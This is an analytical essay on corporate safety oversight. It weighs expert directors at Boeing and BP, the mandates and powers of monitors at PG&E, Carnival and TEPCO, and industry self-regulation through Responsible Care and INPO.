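1. Directors learn about hazards mainly from managers.
2. A director who cannot judge a technical claim cannot challenge it.
3. So a committee without experts tends to approve whatever managers propose.

The Boeing case supports the first premise. Two directors, David Calhoun and Lawrence Kellner, told MacMillan (*Safety was 'a given'*, 2019) that before the first crash nobody had briefed the board on MCAS, the software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. The directors usually met for one day every other month. When they discussed the new aircraft in 2010 and 2011, they talked about cost and speed, and one former member said they took safety for granted.

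But an aeronautical engineer on the board would have depended on the same briefings, so she would not have heard of MCAS either. She might, however, have asked how larger engines mounted farther up the wings would affect the aircraft's balance, and the answer might eventually have led her to MCAS. John Biggs, a former insurance executive who was on the board for some of these discussions, did not remember anyone asking whether the new engines involved a trade-off with safety.

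The second premise is too strong. Charles Elson, a governance specialist at the University of Delaware, told MacMillan that directors need not get involved in designing aircraft, but should satisfy themselves that the design process is safe. Anyone can ask who tested a system, who objected to it, and what happens if a sensor fails. (The last would have been a good question, since investigators believed that a sensor had fed MCAS bad data in both crashes, though it is easy to pick good questions afterwards.)

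Judging the answers is harder, even for a director from the industry. Calhoun had once run General Electric's aircraft engine business, and Fortune (2019) named him among the directors most likely to have relevant safety expertise. Yet after the first crash, he concluded that the engineering behind MCAS was sound and that the crash looked like an anomaly. None of the government bodies with access to the investigation called for a grounding before the second crash either.

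The conclusion fits Pike River, where the committee deferred to managers even though one of its two members was a mechanical engineer. The Health and Safety Executive thought that many of the boards it studied could not act as an "intelligent customer" on safety, meaning one who knows enough to judge specialists' work. But it also described a different failure, at NASA before the Challenger launch and at Brumadinho in Brazil, where a mining company's waste dam collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. In both cases senior people overrode subordinates or contractors who understood the danger better. Expertise was already available, so an expert director would have helped only by preventing it from being overruled.

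### Boeing's board before and after the crashes

In the spring of 2019 Boeing had 13 directors. They included the chief executives of an electricity company and a biotechnology company, former heads of insurance, medical device and telecoms companies, a former ambassador and a former state governor. MacMillan reported that none was an expert in aeroplane safety. Calhoun replied that it made no sense to fill a board with aviation or safety experts, because each director contributed something else. Calhoun said that Kellner, who had run Continental Airlines, knew what airlines needed, and that he himself knew how to manage suppliers.

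The University of Montpellier's *Networks and Wings* argues instead that Boeing's preference for directors from finance and politics narrowed debate and left worried engineers with no advocate on the board. That is plausible, but Boeing had directors from the aviation industry, and they approved the aircraft along with the rest of the board.

The first three members of Boeing's Aerospace Safety Committee all came from the existing board. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Boeing board establishes permanent aerospace safety committee*, they were Kellner, Lynn Good of Duke Energy and the committee's chairman, Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral who had trained on nuclear submarines. Boeing also promised a new director with deep safety experience, and in October 2019 it announced the election of John Richardson, who had just retired as head of the US Navy (Boeing, 2019).

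Boeing shareholders sued the company's directors for neglecting safety, and in 2021 the two sides settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid. According to Bloomberg's *D&O policy responds to Boeing's 737 Max settlement* (2021), Boeing also agreed to add a director with a background in aerospace or safety oversight within a year and to have at least three directors with similar qualifications.

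The expertise requirement was fairly easy to meet. ISS's *Investors Await Boeing 737 Max Settlement* gives the qualification as expertise in aviation or aerospace, engineering, or product safety oversight, so a director could qualify without having worked on an aircraft. When Fortune guessed in 2019 which existing directors might know about safety, its list included Calhoun, the head of a drug company, and a former head of a medical device company. On a generous reading of the requirement, the board that oversaw the 737 MAX might already have had three qualifying directors.

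The settlement also created an ombudsperson to hear employees' safety concerns for five years. But the ombudsperson reports to the chief aerospace safety officer, according to Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, so a concern still has to pass through an executive before it reaches an expert director.

Boeing replaced much of its board. HeraldNet reported that eight of the 13 directors from the time of the crashes would be gone by January 2022. Two years later, just after the door plug blew out of the Alaska Airlines jet, *Boeing's board faces scrutiny yet again* (MacLellan, 2024) reported sharply different views of the board from two governance specialists. Jo-Ellen Pozner of Santa Clara University approved of replacing people from finance, government and trade with experts in aviation and risk, but she thought the newest directors were only now becoming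 fully effective. Nell Minow of ValueEdge Advisors called it a bad board that had felt too little pressure to change, partly because Boeing has only one major competitor. Both could be right, since Pozner was judging the directors' expertise and Minow their incentives.

The best evidence about what they changed comes from an expert panel's February 2024 report to the FAA, and it is discouraging. The panel found that Boeing still gave too little weight to human factors, the study of how people use and misread machines, and sought too little input from pilots on design. These were obvious subjects for a safety committee to pursue after the crashes, because the Lion Air pilots had struggled to switch off software that Boeing's directors had never heard of. The committee may have pressed managers on this and got slow results, but the panel did not report whether it had.

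Boeing's written rules have changed more clearly. In 2019 its governance principles did not contain the word "safety". The current *Corporate Governance Principles* list aerospace, engineering, and safety and quality among the kinds of experience to consider in a new director. Under the *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2024), members should have relevant knowledge or experience "to the extent possible", so the board can still appoint people who have neither.

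### BP's admiral

Paul Anderson joined BP's board on February 1, 2010, less than three months before the Macondo blowout. He had been chief executive of three energy companies, according to Convenience Store News' *BP Board Appoints Non-Executive Director*. But he did not fill the gap in refining and process safety experience that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had wanted BP to close. Running an energy company evidently did not count as such experience, and it probably should not, since a chief executive can spend years in the job without having to judge whether a pressure test has failed.

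After the blowout, BP chose a director who had not made his career in oil. BP's *Directorate Change* (2010) announced the appointment of Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who had directed the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and then led the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US nuclear industry's trade association. He had also served on the Baker panel, so he knew a good deal about what had gone wrong at BP's refineries, but his expertise was in a different technology from the one that had just failed.

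Bowman was still on the safety committee in March 2018, more than seven years after his appointment, according to BP's annual report. BP had kept the expertise it recruited, but his long service doesn't show what he did with it. BP changed much else about safety after the blowout, under pressure from prosecutors and regulators, so any improvement would be hard to credit to one director. Better evidence would be minutes in which he asked for something managers had not offered, followed by a change of plan.

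### Financial experts at banks

Statistical research on expert directors is most developed in banking. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 crisis. These banks did slightly better before the crisis and much worse during it.

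An earlier version, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), covers between 193 and 322 financial institutions a year from 2003 to 2008, each with over $1 billion in assets. Directors counted as experts if they worked at a financial institution, held a finance job elsewhere, taught a subject such as finance or economics, or invested professionally. Experts made up 22 percent of independent directors in 2003 and 27 percent in 2008, and about a quarter of the institutions had none.

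Banks with a larger share of independent directors had less volatile share prices, but prices were more volatile where more of those directors were experts. Large banks with more experts also held less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. They did not lend more against property, so the experts do not seem to have favoured the kind of lending that went wrong.

In a summary of the research, Minton and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that experts understand how shareholders gain from risk. Suppose that a bank has $100 million in assets and owes $90 million to depositors, whom the government insures. It can make safe loans, or risky ones that turn out well half the time:

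| | Bank's assets afterwards | Left for shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Safe loans | $102 million | $12 million |
| Risky loans, good result | $120 million | $30 million |
| Risky loans, bad result | $80 million | $0 |
| Risky loans, on average | $100 million | $15 million |

The risky loans are worth $2 million less overall, but shareholders gain $3 million on average, because the insurer covers the missing $10 million when the loans go bad. A director who understands this and works for the shareholders will favour the risky loans. The other explanation is that experts are more comfortable with complicated products because they know them well.

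Minton and colleagues found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked experts who would simply approve their plans. But they warn against treating the link as causal, because a bank that wants to take risks may recruit people who understand complex trades, and it might have done even worse without them. The result also seems to depend on how an expert is defined. A study by Fernandes and Fich, which Minton and colleagues mention, counted directors' years in banking and reached very different results, though it also covered different banks.

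*Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) found a similar pattern at 200 German cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their boards took more risk and performed no better, which the paper attributes to overconfidence among the entrepreneurs on these boards. Cooperative banks belong to their members and have no stock market investors, so familiarity or overconfidence probably explains this result better than loyalty to shareholders does.

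The shareholder explanation applies less well to aircraft and oil wells, because a disaster can cost shareholders a great deal. Bloomberg estimated that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Familiarity is a bigger worry, because a director who has overseen many difficult wells without a blowout may regard the next one as routine.

### Shared blind spots, isolation and hired advisers

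An expert from the company's own industry may share its mistaken beliefs. Before Macondo, much of the offshore industry wrongly took low injury rates as reassuring, and a veteran of drilling in the Gulf of Mexico might well have told BP's board the same. One remedy is to recruit from another dangerous industry, as BP did with Bowman. But a nuclear engineer who can ask why nobody has tested a safety device may not be able to judge an answer about well pressure.

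Another objection is that other directors can outvote or ignore a single expert. The Health and Safety Executive warns that independent directors are prone to the same group biases as everyone else in the boardroom. The other directors can also stop thinking about safety because one colleague is supposed to understand it. Several experts help with both problems, but only if they think differently. If each spots 60 percent of dangerous proposals and their misses are independent, three experts will together spot about 94 percent (1 − 0.4³). If all three learned the same habits at the same company and miss the same proposals, together they will still spot only 60 percent.

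A board could also get technical expertise by hiring an adviser. BP (2007) appointed Duane Wilson, a former refining executive at ConocoPhillips, to assess its progress on the Baker panel's recommendations, and he reported directly to the chairman of the directors' safety committee. He knew more about refineries than an admiral would. A board can also replace an adviser more easily than a director when the company's main hazard changes. But an adviser has no vote and works only on what the contract covers. Wilson's assignment was BP's US refineries, so it would not have included the Macondo well.

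Advisers also have a reason to please whoever pays them. The Health and Safety Executive found signs, for example at Brumadinho, that contractors may give managers the safety documents those managers want in the hope of future work. It helps if directors hire the advisers and receive the report themselves, as BP's did. Somebody on the board still has to read the report and know what to ask next, and the chairman at Pike River had not read the consultants' warnings.

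## What a monitor may examine, demand and publish

Whether a monitor can do better than Pike River's consultants depends largely on the mandate, which usually takes shape before the monitor has visited a single site. It has to settle eight things:

- Scope: which sites, hazards and promises the monitor may examine.
- Access: whether the monitor may arrive unannounced, question staff and demand records.
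- Power: whether anyone can make the company act on what the monitor finds.
- Appointment: who chooses the monitor, who pays, and who can dismiss them.
- Recipients: who gets the reports.
- Publication: how much outsiders may read.
- Length: how long the monitor stays.
- Ending test: what the company has to achieve before the monitor leaves.

The monitors at BP and TEPCO worked for the companies' boards. Federal courts appointed the monitors at Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, and Princess Cruise Lines, owned by Carnival, after both companies were convicted of crimes.

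### Scope

On September 9, 2010, a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people. A jury convicted the company of six felonies in 2016, and in January 2017 a federal court put it on probation for five years under a monitor. The mandate of the monitor, Mark Filip, originally covered 15 technical requirements for gas pipelines, the company's ethics programme and its general efforts to become safer, but not wildfires. Filip described this mandate in his final report, which the judge attached to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Request for Critiques* (2021).

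PG&E did well on gas. It strength-tested 540 miles of pipeline when the court had asked for 500, and adapted 397 miles for internal inspection tools when the court had asked for about 300. No explosion of its gas pipelines had killed or injured a customer in the eleven years since San Bruno, though that record is weaker evidence than the finished work. PG&E had begun some of that work before the monitor arrived.

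Meanwhile, fires started by PG&E's power lines killed 22 people in October 2017 and 84 in November 2018, when the Camp Fire destroyed the town of Paradise. The court then widened the monitor's mandate to include wildfires, and the monitor's team began inspecting PG&E's tree clearance in the summer of 2019, about two and a half years into the probation.

The mandate of BP's independent expert, Duane Wilson, had a similar gap, since it left out drilling. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, he advised the directors on process safety in the refining business and on its progress with the operating management system, which reached the Macondo well too late. People who write a mandate just after a disaster naturally concentrate on the hazard that caused it. PG&E's mandate was easier to correct because a judge could change the terms of probation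 without the company's consent.

TEPCO gave its Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee a very broad remit. The committee was to oversee TEPCO's transformation into a company with the world's highest level of safety awareness, engineering and communication with society, according to Eco-Business' *TEPCO's nuclear reform monitoring committee launched*. Its chairman was Dale Klein, a former head of the US nuclear regulator.

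A monitor with a broad mandate may still not examine a particular weakness. Klein's committee had been in place for eight years when Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority gave its most serious rating to security lapses at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant. Someone had used an ID card without authorisation there in 2020, and by early 2021 TEPCO had found faulty intruder detection equipment at 15 locations in the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *NRA lifts ban on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa fuel activities*. World Nuclear News' *Security lapses impact Kashiwazaki-Kariwa restart* reports that the regulator found the plant's managers had failed for a long time to check whether security worked.

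It is unclear whether security was part of the committee's job. The description at its launch lists only safety, engineering and communication, but TEPCO's *International Observers and Nuclear Safety at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa* says the committee assessed the plant's "security and safety" for 13 years. If TEPCO is right, the committee either missed the problem or did not make it public. If security was not part of its job, the failures are little evidence of how well it worked.

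After the failures, TEPCO set up a separate review committee for the protection of nuclear material on the regulator's instructions, according to its *Summary of the Improvement Action Report on Unauthorized ID Card Use* (2021). In December 2021 it added another body and apologized in the announcement, *Establishment of an Expert Nuclear Security Assessment Committee* (2021). Specialists seem to find different things. In spring 2024 security experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency praised the plant's managers but asked for more work on insider threats, maintenance and false alarms. Six weeks later, a team that included a member of Klein's committee reviewed preparations for restarting one reactor and found no critical issues. Both teams could be right, since they examined different subjects.

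### Access to sites, people and records

Princess had deliberately dumped oily waste from a ship and tried to cover it up. Its sentence in April 2017 included a $40 million fine, five years of probation, audits by an outside company and a court-appointed monitor. The supervision covered every Carnival ship trading in US ports, and auditors made about 31 visits to ships and six on shore each year.

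Carnival began sending its own teams to ships ahead of the inspections without telling the court. When this came to light in December 2017, the judge ordered the company to stop and added inspections. Carnival soon began a second undisclosed programme. In 2019 it admitted six probation violations, two of them for these visits, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines and its Parent Company Plead Guilty*. It also admitted falsifying training records on two ships and illegally discharging plastic in Bahamian waters.

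Carnival's visits improved only the ships that were about to be inspected, and they hid from the auditors how the rest of the fleet operated. An auditor who estimates the fleet's fault rate from ships that the company has just prepared will get too low a number, however large the sample.

At PG&E, the court ordered regular, unannounced inspections. The monitor's team could question employees and contractors in the field and see tree-clearance records on request. It checked areas with and without PG&E's more thorough tree work. In its first summer, the team inspected about 130 miles of lines that had supposedly received the more thorough work, and more than half of the segments did not meet PG&E's own standard. The Associated Press reported that the problems involved about 2,600 trees, and that in three cases the monitor thought people could have died without quick action.

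The team also compared PG&E's database with what was on the ground. It found power lines missing from the maps and untrimmed trees recorded as finished. PG&E's gas business had kept bad records too. According to Courthouse News, those records were the subject of five of the company's six felony convictions.

TEPCO's committee had a harder start. Klein said in December 2012 that getting accurate information from the company had been difficult at first, according to Claims Journal's *Japan Nuclear Plant Operator Admits Some Safety Measures Neglected* (2012). He thought that TEPCO was changing but that it underestimated how hard the change would be. The committee later reviewed the company's self-assessment and concluded that TEPCO had made significant progress on safety culture, according to World Nuclear News' *Advisory committee reports on Tepco's self-assessment*. JAIF, a Japanese nuclear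 industry association, dates that review to January 2019.

The security failures emerged about two years later. According to the regulator, the company had not noticed its security problems at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. A self-assessment is a poor way to find such problems. The Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee relied on more direct evidence for its 2024 review. Its team spent five days checking the plant and interviewing staff, according to the committee's *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Power Station Unit 7 Restart Preparations Status Report* (2024).

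### Power to require change

PG&E's monitor could inspect and report, but only the judge could add conditions to the probation. A report was often enough to get PG&E to change its practices. After the poor inspection results of summer 2019, PG&E rewrote its instructions for tree workers and retrained them. In areas of thorough tree work, 98.6 percent of trees passed the monitor's inspection that autumn, and 99.5 percent passed in 2021.

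There are so many trees that even a result that sounds excellent can leave many dangerous ones undetected. Extrapolating from both the thorough and the routine work, the monitor estimated that PG&E had missed about 60,000 dangerous trees in its high-risk areas in 2021.

In April 2019 the judge, William Alsup, barred PG&E from paying dividends until it complied with the laws on clearing vegetation. A month later he ordered a committee of the company's board to track progress on the wildfire plan and report to the full board every quarter, in writing and in person. In 2020 he required PG&E to hire about 30 inspectors of its own to oversee the contractors who cleared its trees. He later regretted not demanding more.

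Alsup also thought that, before a windstorm, PG&E should switch off power lines threatened by uncleared trees. The company objected strongly, partly because customers depend on electricity, and he urged the policy but did not order it. PG&E then adopted it voluntarily. By his account, none of PG&E's local distribution lines started a fire in the 2019 fire season despite severe storms, although one of its long-distance transmission lines did. Customers complained about the outages, and PG&E became less strict about switching lines off. In 2020 a tree fell on a live line in a windstorm and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people.

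Alsup's account makes a good case for turning a useful practice into an order, because PG&E could not have relaxed an order without asking him. But he was defending his own earlier proposal. Cutting power also endangers people, and the monitor criticised PG&E for failing to warn some customers with medical needs before cutting theirs.

Carnival's internal investigations took much longer to fix. Reviewers found them inadequate in the first year of probation and repeatedly after that, but the probation office did not ask the court to act until November 2021. Princess then pleaded guilty to a second probation violation. The company admitted that investigators were not allowed to decide the scope of their investigations and that managers had influenced and delayed their drafts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines Pleads Guilty to Second Revocation of Probation*.

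The new agreement set deadlines, with fines of $100,000 for each day of delay, rising to $500,000 after ten days. The monitor had known about the problem for years, so better access would not have solved it. Until then, there had been no penalty for failing to meet a specific requirement by a specific date.

TEPCO's committee could only advise the board, so the directors were free to ignore even sensible advice. After the security failures, for example, the committee told the company not to settle for "abstract reflection" about a lack of safety awareness, according to the news article *Safety blunders fuel Japan's mistrust of nuclear power* (2021).

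### Who appoints the monitor and who gets the reports

BP's board appointed Wilson, and TEPCO's board set up Klein's committee. Directors who choose their own monitor are more likely to trust the monitor's advice, and managers may speak more openly to someone who does not report to a court. But directors can choose someone who is unlikely to challenge them, and they may be partly responsible for the safety problems.

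In October 2021 Carnival's monitor and outside auditor wrote to the judge that the company's culture "seeks to minimize or avoid" information that threatens its top leaders, including the board. If an adviser appointed by the board had written the same letter, the directors would have received it first and could have kept it private.

A company can pay for oversight without choosing who carries it out. After the 2019 violations, Carnival had to pay for 15 additional audits a year, but it did not choose the court's monitor. Paying for oversight threatens its independence less when the company cannot withhold the money or dismiss the person it pays.

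Investigators inside a company need similar protection. Under the 2022 agreement, Carnival's investigative office reports directly to a committee of the board and can start investigations on its own authority. The agreement also limits managers' ability to remove the head of the office. Boeing's ombudsperson, by comparison, reports to an executive.

### Publication

The Baker panel proposed that the monitor report to BP's board and that the board report to the public, according to a summary in Chemical Processing. Shareholders would therefore read the directors' account of the monitor's findings. That account might be accurate, but the directors could soften the findings.

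PG&E's monitor wrote to Judge Alsup, who made the letters public. When the monitor and the company each filed a closing report, Alsup ordered each to criticise the other's in writing and identify anything misleading or incomplete. He asked PG&E to confirm or deny particular claims, including that it would have missed its targets for making power lines more fire-resistant if it had not counted lines rebuilt after fires. Having the company criticise the monitor's report is an easy way to test the monitor's work, because the company knows enough to catch mistakes and has a strong reason to look for them.

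Publication also lets readers check the judge's claims. Alsup wrote that PG&E had killed 113 Californians while on probation. The monitor's list also totals 113 wildfire deaths, but two occurred in a 2015 fire, before the probation began.

Security is the hardest subject to publish. In *Security Incidents at TEPCO Kashiwazaki-Kariwa NPS* (2021), the Nuclear Regulation Authority asked its outside advisers how to reconcile transparency with secrecy, since it had withheld most of the information about the plant's failures. It also worried that secrecy tends to isolate the few people who work on security. Where a monitor cannot publish the details, it could still publish how many serious problems it found and how many remain open. Outsiders could then tell whether the company was fixing the problems, without seeing details that would help an attacker.

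### When the monitor leaves

PG&E's five-year probation expired on January 25, 2022. Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in *Final Comments of District Court upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (2022) that the court had tried hard to rehabilitate the company but he had to "acknowledge failure". He called PG&E a "continuing menace to California". While on probation, the company had started at least 31 wildfires, which burned nearly 1.5 million acres. He estimated that PG&E was still at least seven years from catching up on tree clearance.

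Some victims asked Alsup to extend the probation. He let it end because prosecutors had not asked for more time and the closest precedent suggested that five years was the legal maximum, though part of that precedent's reasoning no longer held.

His verdict is fair to PG&E but perhaps too harsh on the monitor. Of the 111 deaths on the monitor's list from the probation years, 106 were in fires that started before the court widened the mandate to include wildfires. That does not prove the wider mandate saved lives, because a single fire that reaches a town can change the total drastically. The record also looks much worse by burned area, since the Dixie Fire burned more than 960,000 acres in 2021, when the monitor had been inspecting PG&E's tree work for two years.

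PG&E still has monitors. One checks whether the company keeps its promises to the counties that the Dixie Fire damaged, under a court judgment described in the first-year *Annual Compliance Report*. In Sonoma County, a monitor issued 14 deficiencies over inspections of local distribution lines in its first year and none over transmission lines, according to the *Sonoma Annual Compliance Report* (2023). That report records PG&E's assurance that it had inspected every local line structure in the areas of greatest fire danger, but PG&E still had 30 days to supply the supporting data for part of its inspection programme. It would have been better for the monitor to see that data before reporting the assurance.

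TEPCO's committee has no obvious end date. After 13 years it still had the same chairman, who said he was convinced that Kashiwazaki-Kariwa was ready to restart. Long-serving reviewers know the company better than newcomers, but they also find it harder to admit that they missed something for years.

An ending test avoids some of these problems because the company has to meet a condition, not just wait for a fixed date. Japan's regulator, for example, banned TEPCO from moving fuel at the plant until its inspection rating returned to normal. Much then depends on the quality of the test. In May 2016 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board closed its nine-year-old recommendation that BP appoint a director with refinery experience, and accepted other measures instead. It based the decision on a review of measures that BP had submitted, which is weaker evidence than an inspection.

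### Box-ticking and dependence

Critics of monitors say that companies learn to satisfy the monitor without becoming safer. PG&E behaved similarly, but it was trying to meet a state regulator's targets, and the monitor objected.

PG&E had promised to complete a certain number of miles of thorough tree clearance each year in areas of high fire danger. It could count a mile anywhere in those areas. The monitor compared the completed miles with the company's own estimates of risk:

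| Year | Miles completed | Share in the riskiest tenth of the area |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,499 | 18.6% |
| 2020 | 1,878 | 6.3% |
| 2021, to October | 1,304 | 82.8% |

Crews who picked their locations at random would have done about 10 percent of their work in the riskiest tenth. In 2020 PG&E did less than that and still largely met its targets. The Los Angeles Times' *PG&E didn't prioritize meaningfully reducing fire risk, monitor says* (2020) reported that the monitor told the court this in October. That autumn a new chief risk officer set up a committee to direct the work to the most dangerous places. He deserves some of the credit for the rise from 6 to 83 percent, and the figures are not perfectly comparable because PG&E's risk estimates changed from year to year, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

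The monitor could find this because his mandate let him examine both whether PG&E had done the work and whether it reduced risk. A monitor who only counted the miles completed would have approved the 2020 results.

A more serious worry is that a company may come to depend on its monitor. During the monitor's four and a half years, PG&E had five chief executives, five heads of safety and at least 45 different directors. He stayed while almost everyone else changed, and when he left, the company lost much of its memory of what he had found. He warned PG&E not to let deadlines slip once probation ended. He also feared that it would weaken its gas business by moving too many experienced people to wildfire work.

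The best evidence against dependence on a monitor is that PG&E's own quality inspectors eventually found about the same proportion of missed trees as the monitor. A company that can reproduce its monitor's results needs the monitor less. Carnival, by contrast, still lacked an independent office for internal investigations in 2022, after almost five years under supervision. A practical test of whether a monitor can leave would be to have the company's staff inspect the same sites without knowing the monitor's results.

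Defenders of monitors argue that they uncover breaches nobody else would have found, which fits PG&E's tree work better than it fits Carnival. At Carnival, the company and the outside auditor also identified violations. But according to The Maritime Executive, the probation office went to court after the monitor found ships still breaking environmental laws, and an internal report might not have led to that. PG&E was meeting its tree-work targets in the wrong places, and state regulators had approved those targets. PG&E itself said in its *Response to Request for a Final Report* (2021) that its dialogue with the court had led to many concrete safety measures, though a company leaving probation has good reason to speak well of the court.

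### Whether monitored companies offend again

PG&E and Princess both offended again under supervision. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter over the Camp Fire, which happened before its monitor's mandate covered wildfires. Princess broke the terms of its probation on matters its monitor was there to check, so its record is stronger evidence against monitors than PG&E's. But two well-known cases are very weak evidence of how often monitored companies offend again.

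Comparing more companies would also be difficult, because courts are most likely to appoint monitors for the companies they trust least, and monitors find offences that would otherwise stay hidden. Suppose that monitors halve the number of companies that break the law again, from 20 in 100 to 10 in 100. If people discover 80 percent of the repeat offenders among monitored companies but only 30 percent among the others, the official record will show eight repeat offenders with monitors and six without, which would make monitors look harmful.

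A better study would compare companies whose cases went to judges who often appoint monitors with similar companies whose judges rarely do. It would also need a measure of wrongdoing that does not depend on the monitor, such as pollution recorded by satellites or fires investigated by the state.

| Term | BP's adviser | PG&E's monitor | Princess's monitor | TEPCO's committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
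| Scope | Process safety at five US refineries | Gas, ethics and safety; wildfires added after the Camp Fire | Environmental rules on Carnival ships trading in US ports | Nuclear reform in general; role in security unclear |
| Access | Unknown | Unannounced inspections, interviews, records on request | Ship and shore audits, which Carnival secretly prepared for | Difficult at first; later self-assessments and site visits |
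| Power | Advice | Reports to a judge who could add conditions | Reports to a judge; daily fines for missed deadlines | Advice |
| Appointed by | BP's board | Federal court | Federal court | TEPCO's board |
| Reports to | Directors' safety committee | Judge | Judge | TEPCO's board |
| Publication | Baker panel asked the board to report yearly | Letters and final report | Some findings, through the court case | Some reviews |
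| Length | Five years | Five years | Five years | Since 2012 |
| Ending test | None known | None: the legal term expired | None known | None known |

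## What regulators, courts and industry bodies add

PG&E's monitor found the uncleared trees, but only a judge could order the company to hire more inspectors. This suggests that companies keep up their safety reforms only while some outside authority can penalize them for dropping them. BP's record gives this some support, since it used stricter methods in Norway and Britain, where the law required them, than in the Gulf of Mexico. But outside pressure isn't always enough. Four years after the Texas City explosion, BP was still behind on repairs there, even though the regulator was inspecting the plant. It is harder to say whether reforms can last without pressure.

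### When companies keep promises to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, come closest to a direct test. They studied US industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, and found that sites that had promised to police themselves were more likely to do so if regulators watched them and their competitors closely.

That supports the claim, but the study also found that sites were more likely to keep promises made without an explicit threat of punishment. Regulatory pressure (the credible prospect that a public authority will inspect, fine, restrict or stop a company) may therefore work better through frequent inspection than through threats. Short and Toffel think that heavy-handed enforcement can undermine people's own sense that they ought to comply. But regulators may mostly threaten badly run companies, which would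 break more promises anyway.

Sites with a history of breaking the rules were significantly less likely to follow through. This is a concern for reforms made after disasters, because the companies making them often have poor records and are usually acting under threat. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement. Their evidence is about air pollution, which inspectors can check much more often than they can tell whether an explosion was prevented.

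### Responsible Care after Bhopal

Sometimes a whole industry reforms because of one company's accident. In 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade group of about 180 companies that made most of the industry's output, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care.

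Every member had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices, including some on process safety. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to verify. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, quoted a director of the association who called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and noted that the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

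King and Lenox weighted each plant's toxic emissions by how dangerous the chemicals were and compared the result with the total expected for a plant of that size and type. Members started out dirtier than comparable companies. They also improved more slowly than non-members from 1990 to 1996, although the difference was no longer significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies. The evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the same period, so a member could truthfully have reported great progress that the programme did not cause.

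Accidents seem to have gone differently. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, followed 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69 percent. A simple comparison would have suggested the opposite. The slides for the same research, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that members had 1.59 serious accidents a year per 100 plants, against 1.12 at other companies. (An accident counted if it killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.)

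Companies with more dangerous plants may have been more likely to join, so the researchers looked for something that affected joining but not accidents. They chose the share of a company's toxic releases made up of hazardous air pollutants. Federal rules already required companies to cut these pollutants, so a company with a large share could join at little extra cost. Using only the differences in membership that this share explained, the researchers estimated that members avoided 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants.

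The direction of this result is more believable than its size, since the main estimates are significant only at the 10 percent level. A simpler method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That is about 29 percent of the rate implied without the programme, which is the members' actual rate of 1.59 plus the 0.66. The main model also implies that without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants but 6.70 involving process safety or breaches of the codes, which is impossible because the second group is part of the first.

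In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, the same researchers, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), found that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. In their slides, they explain why a programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. Accidents raise a company's insurance and liability costs, and workers have their own reasons to avoid them. Cutting pollution takes expensive equipment, and the law did not regulate several of the pollutants. On this account, Responsible Care helped where members already had something to lose, by getting senior managers' attention. At quarterly regional meetings, chief executives of leading companies pressed those lagging behind.

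The explanation fits the claim about outside costs well, though the researchers offered it after seeing the results. Outside checks alone may not add much. The programme began requiring independent certification in 2005, and *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* found no significant effect on accidents across 1,460 facilities from 1995 to 2010. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

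An industry programme can weaken the pressure that created it. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies more after a major industry crisis, and that this harm shrank once the industry set up its programme. Outsiders may have been right to worry less, but King and Lenox warn that membership in a shared programme can hide careless companies by making them look like careful ones.

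### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

US nuclear utilities had a similar motive after Three Mile Island, since another accident anywhere could have threatened them all. The body they founded, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), is much more intrusive than Responsible Care was. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*, INPO inspectors visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, for five to six weeks at a time. INPO gives each inspected site a score from 1 (best) to 4. When reviewers find a large enough gap, INPO documents it and its causes and works with the plant to close it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

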